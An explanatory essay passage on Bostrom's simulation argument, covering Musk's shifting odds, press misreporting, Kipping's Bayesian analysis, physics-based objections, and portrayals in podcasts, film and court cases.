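Bostrom later gave Musk a different reason to suspect a simulation, in his FAQ under the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" He imagines an extremely prominent person who wonders how they came to be this one person out of billions. Simulators might be more interested in such people than in others. To save computing power, they might run partial simulations in which only a few key figures are detailed enough to be conscious and the rest are extras without experiences. Prominent people would then make up an unusually large share of all simulated minds.

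Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the unsimulated world has eight billion people, one of them world-famous, and simulators run ten simulations in which everyone is conscious and 990 in which only the famous person is. An ordinary person has ten simulated counterparts and one unsimulated one, so the chance of being simulated is 10/11, or 91%. For the famous person, it is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If we are only one-third confident that any of these simulations exist, the chances fall to about 30% and 33%, so fame adds about three percentage points to the chance of being simulated.

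A bolder version of the reasoning has a much larger effect because it treats being famous as a surprising fact that the simulations would help to explain. In the example, the famous person's share of all conscious people is about 91 times as large if the simulations exist as if they don't. If the famous person reasons as though drawn at random from all conscious people, one-third confidence that the simulations exist rises to about 98%. The obvious reply is that somebody has this famous life in either case and will find it surprising, so the surprise is not evidence for the simulations. Bostrom does not settle this dispute, and calls the epistemology of such reasoning "murky".

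Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026, when the interviewer Max Raskin asked him whether his success made him think a simulation more likely. In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he answered that people in positions that simulators would simulate unusually often should raise their credence somewhat, but "I don't think it's a huge effect". He named Donald Trump and Musk as more extreme cases, and thought that having published the simulation argument might also make a person slightly more interesting to simulators. *You Should Believe We Are In A Simulation More If You Are* (Felton, 2026) points out that this reasoning applies only to simulations that leave some people out. It also notes that Musk bases his belief on video games, not on being Elon Musk.

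### Musk since 2016

Musk has kept the argument from games but dropped the odds. On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, he said that either games will become indistinguishable from reality or civilization will end, and concluded: "Therefore, we are most likely in a simulation, because we exist." But our existence shows only that our civilization has not ended yet. It does not rule out the extinction branch, in which civilizations end before they can build simulations. Wall (2018), in *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*, reported that Musk also said the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so other civilizations have had plenty of time to develop the technology. This helps his argument somewhat, but it does not show that any of them survived to use it.

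He repeated the argument on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath on November 30, 2025, changing "40 years" to 50. He called the probability "pretty high", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk on Kamath's WTF Podcast*. He also proposed that simulators keep the most interesting simulations running, so the most interesting outcome is the most likely. This assumes that we are simulated and that we know what simulators find interesting. Historians running an ancestor simulation might prefer an accurate one, even if it was dull.

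Musk also told Kamath that he sometimes felt like "an anomaly in the matrix". Raw Story's *Elon Musk's cryptic 'anomaly in the matrix' texts exposed in new documentary* (2026) describes messages in which he reportedly used the phrase before the 2024 US election. In October 2026 he posted that "Anomalies in the matrix are inevitable", according to The News International's *Elon Musk's cryptic matrix post has people questioning reality* (2026). In an interview that Tablet magazine released on December 1, 2026, he speculated that dark matter might be a bug in the simulation, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary. These remarks have more to do with the film's glitches than with Bostrom's argument.

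The largest change came in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, also in October 2026, when Musk put the chance that we are simulated at 50%. In *Elon Musk diz que há 50% de chance de vivermos em uma*, Rockweew (2026) reports his explanation that at a dinner a physicist had said 0% and a computer scientist 100%, so he thought he should perhaps go with 50%. This averages two people's opinions and involves neither games nor a count of worlds. It also makes base reality at least half a billion times as likely as he had said in 2016. Unlike the earlier figure, it allows a substantial chance of extinction or lack of interest, and somebody who agrees with the trilemma could reasonably accept the 50% estimate.

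## How did the press and popular entertainment report the odds?

Most people who know Musk's "one in billions" came across it in a headline. The Independent ran one in June 2016, above an article that never mentioned Bostrom. That same week Quartz interviewed Bostrom and listed all three of his propositions. It described the technology that civilizations might not survive to build as "ultra-realistic video games", which is slightly inaccurate because Bostrom's argument requires conscious characters, and realistic graphics don't provide them. But its readers could learn that extinction and a lack of interest in running simulations were serious alternatives.

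Other reports kept only the third proposition. Scientific American's account of the Asimov debate said that an advanced civilization "might decide" to simulate its ancestors, and that simple statistics then put us among the simulated. The Conversation credited Bostrom with Musk's conclusion, then rejected it, arguing that a lifelike simulation of a city would need a city-sized computer. Snopes quoted a paragraph of Bostrom's paper with the conditions intact, but then paraphrased him as saying that if an advanced race could build such simulations, we are more likely than not inside one. That doesn't follow, because a civilization able to build them may never do so.

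The 2018 report *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* left Bostrom out and offered a different shortcut, that even one alien civilization that liked running simulations could produce thousands or even billions of fake universes. But if it produced only a thousand, ten million civilizations that ran none would still outnumber them. Lubin, in *Why We're Probably Living in a Computer Simulation*, dealt with the second proposition in half a sentence, saying that if we can create such simulations, "we probably will".

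Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, still left out the argument's conditions, summing up the 2003 paper as proposing that we may all be living in a simulation. The fifty-word headline of Space Daily's *In 2003, an Oxford philosopher named Nick Bostrom published an argument that…* (2026) does include a condition, that advanced civilizations run simulations of their ancestors.

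| Date | Report | Propositions given | The odds as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Scientific American on the Asimov debate | Third only | "much more likely" |
| June 2016 | Quartz | All three | None can be ruled out |
| June 2016 | The Independent on Musk | Bare probability | "one in billions" |
| June 2016 | The Conversation | Third only | "probably not" |
| April 2017 | Snopes | Third only, beside a fuller quotation | "more probable than not" |
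| September 2018 | *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* | Bare probability | "probably" |
| 2020 | Scientific American on Kipping | All three | "about 50–50" |
| September 2025 | Al-Sibai | Third only | "may" |
| June 2026 | Space Daily | Third, with a condition | "more likely", provided that simulations get run |

A handful of reports is too few to tell how common each version was. But the two that gave all three propositions were also the two whose writers had asked Bostrom about the argument.

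### Fifty percent, from a bank

In September 2016 The Independent published *Bank of America analysts think there's a 50 per cent chance…*, but the bank had written that "many scientists, philosophers, and business leaders" believe there is a 20–50% probability that we live in a simulated world. The headline gave only the top of the range and presented other people's beliefs as the analysts' own estimate.

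Bower, in Business Monthly that year, traced the figure to a 41-page research note on the virtual reality industry, which also covered the number of people playing Pokémon Go. Snopes pointed out that the bank was using the idea to interest investors in virtual reality, not to persuade anyone that we are simulated. The note cited the Asimov debate, but of the four panelists who gave a number, only Chalmers, at 42%, fell within the bank's range. Tyson's reported estimate of 50–50 would just fit too.

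### The billionaires who wanted out

A month later, a story spread that two technology billionaires were paying scientists to get us out of the simulation. It came from one sentence in Tad Friend's October 2016 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Friend wrote that many people in Silicon Valley had become obsessed with the simulation hypothesis, and that two billionaires had gone "so far as to secretly engage scientists" to work on an escape.

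Retellings of Friend's sentence added details within days. Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help breaking humans out of the computer simulation* (2016) described the two as "apparently pouring money" into the project, though Friend had mentioned no sum. Cafolla's *Tech billionaires funding ways to break us out of the Matrix* (2016) added the reference to the film. By October 14, Enterprise's *We're already living in the Matrix?* (2016) was repeating a claim that Musk was one of the two, though Friend's sentence gives no reason to believe it.

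Friend didn't name the billionaires or the scientists, or say what the work consisted of. His sentence is decent evidence that someone told him about such work and that he found the account credible, but it is no evidence that an escape is possible or that anyone had a method. Bostrom says trying to hack the simulation would be foolish because it can't work, and even more foolish if it could, like trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together.

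Critics have since asked why the idea appeals to people in technology. Smith, in *We Are Not Living in a 'Video Game Simulation'*, thought the argument had lost some of Bostrom's rigor in a version made to excite a "thought leader", who could then get everyone else talking about it. Current Affairs' *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a "Simulation"* (2022) tied the idea to Mark Zuckerberg's plan to have people spend as much time as possible in virtual reality, which it called a nightmare. A commercial motive is plausible for a company that sells virtual worlds, and the bank's note fits the same pattern. It explains less about Musk, who sells cars and rockets, and a motive for liking an idea doesn't show whether the idea is true.

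In its episode *No, We Don't Live in a F---ing Simulation!*, the podcast *Our Opinions Are Correct* put the same question to two critics of the industry and concluded that anyone who would trap us in a simulation must be a sociopath. That view would support Bostrom's second proposition if nearly all advanced civilizations shared it.

In October 2026 Michael Marshall criticized technology billionaires in The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation…*. He approached the subject through Plato's prisoners, who mistake shadows on a cave wall for the world, and Descartes' demon. The American magazine Skeptic's *I am Not Living in a Computer Simulation, and Neither Are You* also presented the idea as a new form of Descartes' doubt, revived by a famous astrophysicist and a billionaire. These comparisons fit *The Matrix* better than they fit Bostrom's argument. Motherboard raised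 the more useful objection to Musk, that his "two options" left out a third.

### Kipping's calculation

The publicity also prompted an academic paper, Kipping's *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). Kipping cited Musk's remark and suggested that it may be why the media so often called the idea highly probable. He objected that anyone who simply counts simulated realities against the one base reality has already assumed that the simulations exist, and he set out to account for the uncertainty about whether they do.

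He first merged extinction and lack of interest into one "physical hypothesis", under which nobody ever simulates conscious beings. The rival hypothesis is that there is a base reality and N simulated ones. No evidence favored either, so he gave each a prior (a probability assigned before looking at the evidence) of one half.

The evidence is then only that we exist and think. Kipping held that this was certain to be true of somebody under both hypotheses, so it favors neither, and each stays at one half. If the physical hypothesis is true, we are in base reality for sure. If the other is true, the chance is 1/(N + 1). Weighting the two cases equally gives

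chance of base reality = ½ + ½ × 1/(N + 1)

chance of being simulated = ½ × N/(N + 1)

The second figure is 25% with one simulation, 45% with nine and 49.99995% with a million, and it stays below 50% however many simulations there are.

The arithmetic is right, and it uses the same formula that we used earlier to test Musk's odds, with the credence in Bostrom's first two propositions set at one half. But the one half in the answer comes from Kipping's own assumption. The merger also makes the alternatives slightly stronger than Bostrom's, which allow a few civilizations to run simulations as long as the share is close to zero. Some philosophers would also dispute the claim that our existence favors neither side, because they think a person should expect to be in a world with more people in it.

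Kipping repeated the calculation with the added evidence that we have not produced any simulations ourselves. If each civilization that runs simulations runs L of them, and simulations nest many levels deep, the chance that we live in base reality becomes 1/(2 − 1/L). For L = 10 that is about 53%, the same small shift that Gott's argument produced for a branching tree, and it also approaches one half as L grows. One step is doubtful, though correcting it hardly changes the number. Kipping reasoned that if simulations exist, the base civilization must have made some, so a civilization without any cannot be the base one. But the base civilization also has a long history before its first simulation, and we could be living in that period.

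If we started simulating conscious beings, the physical hypothesis would be false and only the other would remain. In the tree of 1,111 universes described earlier, 111 run simulations, and only one of those is the base, so our chance of being in base reality would drop to about 0.9%. Two sentences in the paper contradict its equations. One says that the probability of base reality is below 50%, but it is above 50% according to its equations. The other says that the chance of being *simulated* would fall toward zero if we built simulations, but it would rise toward one.

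Scientific American reported all this under the headline "Do We Live in a Simulation? Chances Are about 50–50". The article itself explained the trilemma, compared the priors to a coin flip, and quoted Kipping asking how Musk could assume that the first two propositions are false. But a reader who saw only the headline would think that an astronomer had calculated the odds to be even. Kipping had called one half the most generous figure one could give. He told the magazine that the simulation hypothesis ought to be less likely than the alternative because it is so much more complicated.

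Bostrom accepted that the result was compatible with his argument but called the equal priors "rather shaky". He said one could just as well divide the probability equally among his three propositions, giving each a third, or divide it some other way and get any answer one liked. If we count war, disease and a failed experiment as three separate ways of dying out, there are five possibilities, and the simulation hypothesis gets one fifth. If we instead count simulations run by historians, artists and tour operators separately, it gets three fifths. This objection defeats the "50–50" figure but not Kipping's criticism of Musk, which needs only *some* real doubt about whether simulations exist.

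### Science disproves the Matrix

According to Bostrom's FAQ, some media made the opposite mistake and took a 2017 physics paper as proof that we are not living in a simulation. The paper, by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, was about quantum Monte Carlo, a method that uses random sampling to study large groups of quantum particles on ordinary computers. They argued that the method cannot efficiently handle certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect, an unusual way in which electrons conduct in a strong magnetic field. Bostrom points out that simulators could use quantum computers, or could skip the particles and produce only what we see, including the readings on our instruments.

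The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a more careful complaint on her blog Backreaction (2017). She argued that the hypothesis is a bold claim about the laws of nature by people who ignore what physicists know about them. For instance, a universe built from ordinary bits would show no quantum effects. This is a strong objection to the idea that the universe *is* a computer, but a weaker one to a simulation that only has to look right to the people inside.

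Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that would still match observations of high-energy neutrinos. Vazza found that even the last would take an astronomically large amount of energy, and concluded that no universe with our physics could simulate ours. Bostrom replies that critics who require a fully comprehensive simulation miss the point. That doesn't fully answer Vazza, because the third estimate already assumes a reduced simulation. A better reply is that simulators wouldn't need to compute neutrinos at all if they could fake the detector's output.

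Vazza allows that such a simulation could run in a universe with very different physics. That exception is of limited help to Bostrom's argument, because a civilization simulating its own past would presumably share our physics.

Kipping shares Tegmark's worry that the physics we know may hold only inside the simulation, so he thinks no physical argument can settle whether we live in one. He adds that the simulators may not need to deceive anyone, because people who have never seen base reality have nothing to compare their world with.

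Mir Faizal and colleagues at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus made the boldest claim, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no computer could be running the universe. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal's group argued that a complete description of reality therefore needs an understanding that no algorithm can supply. In November 2025 the Russian site Hi-News.ru announced that scientists had proved our universe is not a simulation. The following July, LampLighter (2026), a user of the news forum Drudge Retort, posted a Computerworld report of the claim under the title "Scientists: No, we're not Living in a Simulation".

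The inference fails because running a system doesn't require proving every truth about it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Any laptop can run it, yet no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether all the cells will end up off. A simulated world could likewise contain questions that its computer can't answer.

Even a sound proof that nobody can build ancestor simulations would not refute Bostrom's argument. His first proposition covers the case in which no civilization ever becomes able to run them, and Kipping therefore classes such objections under it.

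### Rogan's fourth option

Bostrom appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on September 12, 2019, and they reached the simulation argument after about an hour and a quarter. They spent much of the remaining time on Rogan's objection that we might simply be living before such simulations exist. Bostrom's answer is easier to follow with numbers.

Suppose there is one original history, and the descendants of the people in it later run 999 faithful simulations of it. In each of the thousand histories, Rogan says on a podcast in 2019 that the simulations haven't happened yet. He is right only in the original, and he can't tell from the date whether he is in it, because the date is the same in all thousand.

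The "fourth option" isn't a separate possibility. If no simulations are ever run, one of Bostrom's first two propositions is true. If a great many are run, we could still be in the original history, but anyone who guessed so would be right only by luck. Rogan could reasonably have doubted that the simulations would ever be run, which is consistent with the argument. He could also have rejected the indifference principle, as Weatherson did.

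Later, on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, Rizwan Virk argued that if we can build realistic simulations within 50 to 100 years, any slightly older civilization has almost certainly done so already, and that the odds that we are in one are therefore above 99%. His argument assumes that older civilizations exist and that they wanted to build such simulations. Unlike Musk, Virk distinguished a version in which we are players with avatars from one in which we are all computed characters.

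### Television, film and the courts

"Champagne Papi", a 2018 episode of the television series *Atlanta*, treated Bostrom's argument as comedy. At a mansion party, Darius explains it to a guest who has eaten a cannabis edible, and she ends the night insisting that everyone is fake. Bostrom's conclusion is nearly the reverse, because he counts simulated people only if they are conscious. Splice Today, complaining about the idea's spread, wrongly said that Bostrom needs simulations the size of the whole perceptible universe and that he reached a conclusion *The Matrix* had already presented.

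In his documentary *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2021), Rodney Ascher interviews people who believe they live in a simulation, and shows several of them as computer-animated figures. He also includes Bostrom and Joshua Cooke, who describes by telephone from prison how he killed his adoptive parents in Virginia in February 2003, when he was 19. Cooke had been obsessed with *The Matrix*, and his lawyers considered arguing that he believed he was living in it. He pleaded guilty instead, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years.

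Tonda Lynn Ansley, who shot her landlady in Ohio in 2002, also referred to the film. A court found her not guilty by reason of insanity, a verdict based on her mental illness and not on the film's content.

These crimes belong more to the film's history than to the argument's. Bostrom's paper came out in April 2003, two months after Cooke's crime. The argument also doesn't make other people's lives matter less, since the inhabitants of an ancestor simulation can suffer and die. Bostrom advises anyone who suspects they are in a simulation to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to other people and animals. The partial simulations he imagines for famous people would contain some extras without experiences, but nobody inside could tell who they were.

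### How many people believe it?

No representative poll appears to have asked people whether they think they live in a simulation, so the extent of public belief is unknown. The sold-out museum debate and the long podcasts are evidence of interest rather than belief, since people also enjoy ideas they think are false. The bank referred to "many scientists, philosophers, and business leaders" and the New Yorker to "many people in Silicon Valley", but neither cited a survey.
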